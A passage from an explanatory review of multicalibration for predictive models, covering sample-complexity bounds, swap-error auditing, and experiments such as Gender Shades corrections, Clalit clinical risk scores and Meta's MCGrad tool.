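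A predictor can pass the degree-2 tests and still make serious errors. Suppose that equal numbers of people score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and that their true rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The errors are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. These add up to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by the scores, so the predictor passes both tests exactly. But no score is right, and people with a 30% risk get scores of 0.2 and 0.5. The degree-3 test gives only 0.006, which would pass at a tolerance of 0.01. Low-degree tests are suitable when the concern is overconfidence or overall squared error, but they are a poor substitute for calibration when a decision depends on one particular score.

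### More than two outcomes

The savings are largest when the outcome has many classes, such as the diagnosis a patient will receive. With l classes, a prediction is a list of l probabilities, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with l. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* compares how many examples two approaches need to reach degree-k multicalibration with tolerance α. Training for it directly takes on the order of l(d + k)/α⁴ examples, where d is the VC dimension of the function class. Achieving full multicalibration first takes a number that grows as 1/α⁴⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, which is 1/α²⁴ with five classes.

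These are upper bounds, so they can exaggerate the gap, which later work has narrowed. Dwork and colleagues reduced the main term for full multicalibration to about (1/ε)ˡ, where ε is their tolerance. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), predicting the average of an outcome with d coordinates takes a power of d + 2. Probabilities for l classes have l − 1 free coordinates, which suggests a power of l + 1, or 6 for five classes. The growth with the number of classes seems to be real, but it is much slower than the 2022 comparison implied.

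Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that predicting several linked statistics of one numerical outcome takes a similar amount of data. Predicting the mean, variance and skewness of the length of a hospital stay together takes about ε⁻⁵ examples. Dropping the mean would not reduce the data needed, because variance alone may be impossible to multicalibrate. If one patient always stays one day and another always stays two, each has a variance of zero, but the two together have a variance of 1/4. No predictor of variance can be right for each patient separately and also for the pair.

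### How many examples yes-or-no outcomes need

Research on yes-or-no outcomes has used several definitions of error, which makes the results hard to compare. The 2026 papers mostly use

ε = the largest value, over groups c, of Σᵥ |E[c(x)·1{f(x) = v}·(y − v)]|,

which adds up a group's errors over all the scores v. For the 0.9/0.1 group it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The α of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limits the error at each score separately, and only for groups with at least a share γ of the population, so an α of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1 are different promises.

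Collina and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, restated the older results in terms of ε. The 2018 algorithm uses about log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) examples, where |C| is the number of groups. A group smaller than γ can add at most γ to the new error, so setting α and γ both near ε gives about ε⁻⁷. Two later methods that also search the class with a learning algorithm needed ε⁻⁸ and ε⁻¹⁰. Methods that go through a list of all the groups needed far fewer examples, ε⁻⁴ in 2022 and ε⁻³ in 2025.

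A rough calculation explains the cube. Suppose the predictor rounds its scores to multiples of 1/K. Rounding adds an error of about 1/K, and chance variation in n examples, summed over K scores, adds about √(K/n). Keeping both below ε requires K ≈ 1/ε and n ≈ 1/ε³. Plain calibration needs only n ≈ 1/ε², because the predictor can give everyone the same score, the overall average.

Collina and colleagues proved that multicalibration has no such shortcut. In their hard example, the population has about 1/ε types of people, whose risks rise in small steps with details of size about ε that the learner does not know. A small collection of groups forces any multicalibrated predictor to stay close to the true risks, so it has to get most of those details right. Detecting a difference of size ε takes about ε⁻² examples of each type, so 1/ε types require about ε⁻³ examples in total. The number of groups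 in the example grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

The extra examples are unnecessary if the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. A collection of |C| groups divides the population into at most 2^|C| cells, and a learner can estimate the average in each cell from about 2^|C|·ε⁻² examples in total. At ε = 0.1, that is about 800 examples for three groups but could be about 100 million for twenty, so this method is useful only when there are very few groups.

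The same cube appears when a predictor must handle people one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose, and the error is added up over T predictions. In *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), Collina, Lu, Noarov and Roth proved that the total error must be at least of order T^(2/3), which matches existing algorithms up to logarithmic factors. For a million predictions, that is an average error of about 0.01. The proof needs only three groups if membership can depend on the prediction: people whose scores are well above their true risk, people whose scores are well below it, and everyone else. A predictor that adjusts its scores to cancel random errors fails on one of the first two groups, while one that reports true risks accumulates random errors in the third. Plain calibration is slightly easier, because a known method keeps the total error to a power of T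 very slightly below 2/3. If membership cannot depend on the prediction, the proof needs a number of groups that grows as log³T.

### Randomised scores

The best methods for a fixed dataset run this kind of one-at-a-time algorithm through the examples and average the predictors it produces. The result is randomised, so two identical patients may get different scores. Fixing the random choices in advance can ruin calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) illustrates this with two equally common types of patient, one that never goes to hospital and one that always does. A predictor gives the first type a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise a score of 2/3. For the second type it reverses the probabilities. A third of the people who score 1/3 then go to hospital, as do two thirds of those who score 2/3, so both scores are correct.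 But if each type must always receive the same one of those two scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

This cannot happen when every type is very rare, because the random choices average out. When a type is very common, the learner can estimate its risk directly. Types between these extremes are too common for the random choices to average out reliably and too rare for the learner to estimate their risk well. Noarov and Roth therefore build a confidence interval for each type from its number of appearances, and train a randomised predictor whose scores stay near those intervals. The more common a type is, the less its score can vary, so they can then safely fix the random choices. The resulting predictor is deterministic and still needs only about ε⁻³ examples, while earlier deterministic methods needed about ε⁻⁶.

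Noarov and Roth also showed that satisfying any finite list of tests of the form E[a(x, f(x))(f(x) − y)] takes about ε⁻² examples, times the logarithm of the number of tests. Degree-k multicalibration has k tests per group, so for yes-or-no outcomes it also needs only about that many examples. Omniprediction takes on the order of ε⁻² examples for many families of losses. It needs calibration only on tests of whether a score lies above some cut-off, which is a weaker requirement than bounding the full sum over scores.

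Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, determined how many examples are needed to satisfy the condition from the omniprediction proof. A randomised predictor needs about ε^(−5/2). It rounds scores at random, so that 0.34, for example, becomes 0.3 with probability 60% and 0.4 with probability 40%. The average stays at 0.34, and with well-chosen grid points most of the rounding errors at neighbouring scores cancel. A deterministic predictor needs about ε^(−8/3) examples, and the known method for training one can take exponential time. Randomisation reduces the data needed here, but not for full multicalibration.

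The bounds below are for ε = 0.1 and leave out constants, logarithms and the size of the class. For omniprediction, ε is the extra loss compared with the best benchmark rule.

| Guarantee | Examples needed | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration over the whole population | ε⁻² | 100 |
| Omniprediction | ε⁻² | 100 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised | ε^(−5/2) | 320 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic | ε^(−8/3) | 460 |
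| Multicalibration, best possible | ε⁻³ | 1,000 |
| Multicalibration, 2018 algorithm | ε⁻⁷ | 10,000,000 |

The last column omits factors that can be large, so an insurer can't use it as the number of records to collect. The comparison between rows is more reliable, and suggests that making good decisions for many loss functions requires less data than full multicalibration.

### Large classes and outside auditors

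The ε⁻³ methods of Collina and colleagues and of Noarov and Roth work through every group, which is impossible for a class such as all small decision trees. In October 2026, Okoroafor reached the same power of ε with an algorithm that uses the class only through requests for the rule that best fits a set of weighted labels. It needs about d/ε³ examples, where d is again the VC dimension, while listing the groups would take about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 examples instead of 11,000. Okoroafor proved that when d is at least about 1/ε, no method limited to a reasonable number of such requests can avoid this gap for every class. The proof uses specially built classes, so fewer examples might still be enough for small decision trees. Computation is also a problem, because the algorithm makes about d/ε⁶ requests, or 100 million in this example.

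As the previous section explained, measuring the error of somebody else's predictor can be harder than learning a good one. The stricter measure that avoids the difficulty is called *swap multicalibration*. It finds the worst group separately at each score and adds up those errors:

Σᵥ max over c of |E[c(x)·1{f(x) = v}·(y − v)]|.

For a predictor with m different scores, an auditor can compute this on a sample with 2m requests for a best-fitting rule, while the obvious method for the ordinary error takes 2ᵐ. With ten scores, both are manageable, at 20 and 1,024 requests. With a hundred scores, they take 200 and about 10³⁰. The easier computation needs more data, about md/ε² examples compared with (d + m)/ε² for the ordinary error. At d = 100, m = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 examples compared with 11,000.

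A regulator can certify a predictor by showing that its swap error is small, because the ordinary error is never larger. A large swap error is less conclusive, because the ordinary error may be much smaller. Suppose each of ten scores goes to a tenth of the population, and each score is wrong for a different group and right for the other nine. The ordinary error is measured on one group across all the scores, so it includes only one of the ten errors. The swap error includes all ten because it can use a different group for each score. A developer could therefore fail the swap test with an ordinary error only a tenth as large.

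An auditor who needs the ordinary error can still get a range for it. Okoroafor gives a method with fewer than 4m requests that, apart from sampling error, never overstates the error and understates it by a factor of at most √m. With ten scores (m = 10), a reading of 0.02 means the true error lies between 0.02 and about 0.063. With a hundred scores, the upper limit is 0.2, which is too high to be reassuring. A regulator could reasonably ask companies to use few scores or to meet the swap standard from the start. Meeting the swap standard takes about d/ε³ examples with unlimited computation, and about d/ε⁴ with the efficient algorithm known so far.

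## Experiments and systems in use

The theorems describe worst cases, so experiments are needed to find out how far ordinary models are from multicalibration and whether correcting them is worth the data it takes.

### A face classifier

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades project tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three were about 90% accurate on a popular benchmark, but they were up to 34 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. In *Multiaccuracy* (2019), Kim, Ghorbani and Zou reproduced the problem in their own classifier and tried to correct it without retraining.

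The researchers trained a neural network on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and it reached 98.4% accuracy on other CelebA photographs. They then used the Gender Shades photographs, which are much better balanced by gender and skin colour, with 855 for the correction and 415 for testing. An auditor, here a simple linear regression, searched for image features that correlated with the network's errors. The algorithm adjusted the predictions and ran the auditor again, stopping after five rounds. The auditor had the correct labels for the 855 faces but no information about skin colour.

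| Error rate on test faces | Original network | After correction | After retraining the last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Women | 21.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Among the roughly 89 test faces of darker-skinned women, errors fell from about 35 to 11. Errors for lighter-skinned men rose by one. For men as a whole, they rose from about one to four, too few to tell whether the correction does harm. Kim and colleagues proved a limit on such harm, but it is loose, since under it a group's error can triple and then rise by a small constant.

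Retraining did better in every row, but it requires access to the network's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have. Both methods learned from the same well-balanced set of 855 faces, so much of the improvement may come from the new data rather than the method.

### What ordinary training already achieves

A developer with extra labelled data can use it to correct a model or to train a better one. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues compared the two options on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. Any data used for correction came out of the training set, so the uncorrected models had more training data.

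The experiments also included older methods that ignore groups. *Platt scaling* replaces a score s with 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))), choosing a and b to fit the recorded outcomes. *Isotonic regression* fits a curve that can have any shape as long as it never goes down. Both methods apply one curve to everybody, so neither could help the insurer whose predictor gave a score of 0.5 to all four combinations of sex and clinic.

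The table gives the calibration error of the worst-off group on a dataset of about 11,000 people, where the task was to predict medical visits. The game-based algorithm is a 2023 method by Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao.

| Type of model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | 2018 algorithm | Game-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
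| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

Models that were well calibrated overall, like the first two, had little to correct. The neural network's apparent gain from the game-based algorithm was smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. The other two models were initially badly calibrated and improved a lot, though isotonic regression achieved most of the gain for naive Bayes.

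In the 2018 algorithm's column, every row has the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%. Presumably the setting that performed best on validation data used the whole training set for correction and left none to train the original model. For the neural network, that meant losing almost three percentage points of accuracy. These figures therefore give little evidence of how a light correction would affect a good model.

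The multicalibration algorithms did better on other datasets. On mortgage applications they lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.05, even for well-calibrated types of model, although they also reduced the neural network's accuracy by about 2%. On images and text, the 2018 algorithm helped in five of six experiments. Its best result was on images of lymph-node tissue, where the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. On online comments it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

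These results took a lot of tuning. Over 30 tabular experiments, at least 15 different settings of the game-based algorithm came out best, and many settings made no improvement. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first, since it is fast and has nothing to tune. Their advice applies to yes-or-no outcomes and a short list of fairly broad groups. They did not test the very large classes of groups for which the theory was built.

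### Why training can be enough

The stopping argument for the 2018 algorithm helps explain these results. In that argument, correcting an average error of d in a cell with a share m of the population lowers the squared error by m·d². Now suppose that training has already brought the squared error within ε of the lowest that any model of the same type can reach, and that the corrected model would also be of that type. The correction cannot gain more than ε, so

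m·d² ≤ ε, which gives |d| ≤ √(ε/m).

With ε = 0.001, a cell with 10% of the population can be off by at most 0.1. A cell with 1% can be off by as much as 0.32, so the protection is weak for small groups.

The assumption about types is the hardest to satisfy. A small decision tree usually can't include a correction and stay small. A large neural network can come close, because it needs only a few extra units to apply a rule such as "if this person is in the group and the score is in this interval, add 0.1". Jarosław Błasiok and co-authors formalised this as a theorem for large networks, but their proof assumes idealised training. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) point out in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the proof also does not show which groups a network of a given size protects, so a developer still has to measure the errors.

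### Clinical risk scores

Clalit Health Services insures more than half of Israel's population. In early 2020 it wanted to identify the members most at risk from COVID-19, but it had no records of individual COVID-19 patients from which to build a model. Barda, Riesel and colleagues, including Rothblum, built one in two stages, described in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (2020).

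Barda and colleagues first developed a predictor of severe respiratory infection or sepsis from the records of 1,050,000 members, 11,718 of whom had suffered one of these within a year. They then adjusted its predictions to match the death rates that China had reported for COVID-19 patients by age and sex, after allowing for differences between the two populations. The algorithm shifted the predictions for each group until the group's average was within 1% of its target. They call this multicalibration, but it is multiaccuracy, because it only corrects group averages. They had also planned to adjust for existing illnesses, but did not trust the published figures.

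Clalit began using the model in mid-March, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death. Staff phoned members whose predicted risk of death was at least 10%, and the model also influenced who got tested and whether patients stayed at home. The researchers later checked it on 4,179 patients, of whom 143 had died, and compared it with the list of high-risk conditions published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

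| Rule for "high risk" | Patients flagged | Share of deaths among those flagged | Death rate of flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, risk of 10% or more | 8% | 71% | 30% |
| Model, risk of 5% or more | 15% | 88% | 20% |
| CDC list | 40% | 98% | 8% |

At the 5% cut-off, the model flagged about 1,000 fewer patients than the CDC list but missed about 17 deaths, compared with about 3 for the list. This is a good result for deciding whom to phone. It is weaker evidence for the correction step, because the ranking of patients probably came mostly from the original predictor. The correction made the predicted risks much more realistic, but the uncorrected scores were for a different outcome and were bound to be too low. The main calibration plot also pools all patients, so it does not test accuracy within groups.

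A second Clalit study, *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021), examined two widely used scores, one for heart disease and stroke and one for bone fractures, on more than a million patients each. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups formed by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Correction reduced the variance across groups of the gap between average prediction and average outcome by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. The standard deviation fell to about 11% and 24% of its original size, respectively.

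The researchers tested the corrected scores on patients whom the algorithm had not seen. But the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes that every group had at least 5,000 members and that all the patients came from Clalit's own population. The main measure also compares averages, which is close to what the algorithm corrects.

In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, an overlapping team that now included Reingold (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) corrected models on one population and tested them on others that differed in place and time or through migration. The correction still lowered the average group error by 71.8%.

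*The Effects of Multicalibration on Fairness Violations in Personalized Prediction Models* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis from outside this circle, reports less encouraging results. It applied the 2018 algorithm to three clinical datasets, looking for groups that did worse when a model used their membership. The algorithm succeeded with only one of four ways of preparing the data, which balanced groups and outcomes for training but kept their natural frequencies for the correction. On a mortality dataset, this removed all such harms, as measured by calibration error and by error rate, except in random forests, which did not improve. With the other three, imbalances in the data either hid the errors that the algorithm needed to find or left it nothing to correct.

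### MCGrad

The largest known use of multicalibration is at Meta, where Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe a tool that runs on hundreds of models and makes over a million predictions a second. According to them, engineers struggled to list the groups that needed protection, so MCGrad asks only which features to use. It finds the groups itself by gradient boosting with small decision trees:

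1. Take the existing model's score and convert it to log-odds, F = log(f/(1 − f)).
2. Train boosted trees to predict what to add to F. Their inputs are the person's features and the current score f.
3. Multiply the new total by a constant, usually close to 1, to make up for the deliberately small steps that boosted trees take.
4. Convert back to a score and repeat from step 2, stopping when the loss on held-out data no longer falls.
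5. Train again on all the data, using the number of rounds found in step 4.

Including the score among the inputs is what makes this a multicalibration method. A tree can split on sex, then on clinic, then on whether the score lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the people who end up together form a cell like those in the 2018 algorithm. If the trees fit well, training leaves

E[h(x, f_old(x))(y − f_new(x))] ≈ 0

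for every tree h. This is nearly multicalibration, except that the old scores define the cells while the equation tests the new ones. Once further rounds barely change the scores, the mismatch disappears.

Meta researchers later proved in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that the smallest change between rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds, if each round is accurate enough. Their bound on the error for new data is much weaker. It falls with the sixth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. Their experiments confirmed that too many rounds hurt performance on held-out data.

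Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, of Cornell and Ben-Gurion University, independently analysed this kind of boosting. They showed that it gives multicalibration for every group in a class if the trees can express the necessary corrections and the final scores are rounded to a grid. Without the rounding, the calibration error can be arbitrarily large. The method rounds only at the end, not in every boosting round, but it does not necessarily need fewer examples than the roughly ε⁻⁴ that standard boosting methods need.

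Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, starting each time from a logistic regression. They measured the error on a short list of groups chosen in advance, mostly from Hansen's study, and on a very large collection of automatically generated groups. The table shows the average reduction in error.

| Method | Generated groups | Groups chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
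| One round of boosting with very small trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| 2018 algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets for the generated groups, but on only 5 for the groups chosen in advance. The comparison on generated groups favours MCGrad, because the second and fourth methods correct only the groups they are given. On the groups chosen in advance, MCGrad roughly ties with a simpler method, which is still impressive because it was not given those groups. MCGrad is also much faster when there are many groups. With 1,000 groups, it takes about 20 microseconds to make a prediction, while the 2018 algorithm takes about 5,000.

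In live tests, Meta's engineers added MCGrad to 27 models that already used Platt scaling. It significantly improved the chosen measure for 24 of them, and Meta adopted it for those. On a second platform, MCGrad improved *log loss*, a penalty that is heaviest for confident wrong predictions, in 88.7% of about 120 models, with a median improvement of 1.4%. In a later batch of 65 models, 80.3% improved, with a median improvement of 0.9%, but in the worst tenth log loss rose by at least 1.75%. Early stopping is supposed to prevent such increases. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse in the first batch, and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

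### Why the results differ

Tax and colleagues write that their experience contradicts Hansen's finding that isotonic regression often does as well as the special algorithms. The two studies conflict only partly, since both found very little to correct in a logistic regression on the medical-visits data. Hansen's largest tabular dataset had about 200,000 people, while MCGrad's biggest gain, a 93% reduction, came on one with 3.2 million. Hansen's results on images and text also suggest that the special algorithms need plenty of data.

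The starting models matter too. Logistic regression cannot represent most interactions between features unless someone adds them by hand, so boosted trees can add a lot. Meta's live tests started from boosted trees, which is a harder test, but they compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, which can be a weak baseline. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives a census example about laptop ownership in which the multicalibration error was 0.047 before recalibration. Isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.406.

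In the live tests, MCGrad improved a standard measure of ranking in 24 of the 27 models, in one case from 0.18 to 0.24. Recalibrating with a rising curve, as Platt scaling does, could not have done this, because it never changes the order in which a model ranks people. MCGrad's trees must have captured patterns that the original models missed. An ordinary boosted model with more training might have captured them too, but the live tests did not include one.

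The two studies also measure error differently. Hansen's measure gives the size of the error. Meta's divides the largest gap in any range of scores by the gap expected from chance, so it shows how strong the evidence is that an error exists. Suppose a group's scores are all near 0.5 and 0.01 too high. With 10,000 members, chance produces a standard deviation of √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, and Meta's measure is 2. With a million members, Meta's measure is 20, although the predictions are no worse. Hansen's measure would be about 0.01 in both cases. A large reduction on Meta's scale can therefore come from correcting errors too small to affect any decision.

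### Better predictions and fair treatment

The MCGrad paper evaluates a tool its own authors built, and all but one of them work at Meta. Outsiders can rerun the public experiments because the code is available, but they can't repeat the live ones. The published live results show better predictions on average but include no figures for separate groups, so predictions could have become worse for some people. For example, if the loss falls by 0.01 for 95% of users and rises by 0.1 for the other 5%, the average loss still falls.

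Accurate predictions for every group do not guarantee that people are treated fairly, but there is some evidence that such predictions help in medicine. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a study of heart-disease risk scores by Agata Foryciarz and colleagues. Recalibrating the scores for each group brought treatment decisions closer to clinical guidelines than equalising error rates did.

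Other researchers worry that recalibration can hide a problem. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises adjusting a score without asking why it was wrong. Its main example is the Framingham heart-disease score, which was developed on a mostly white population and overestimated risk for Japanese American and Hispanic men and for Native American women. The researchers who recalibrated it used each group's own average risk factors and disease rate, but did not discuss what had caused the errors. If doctors miss more cases in one group, the recorded outcomes are biased, as in the parole example, and recalibration would lower the scores of people who already receive too little care. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends that anyone comparing a model's performance across groups also state their assumptions about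 such causes.
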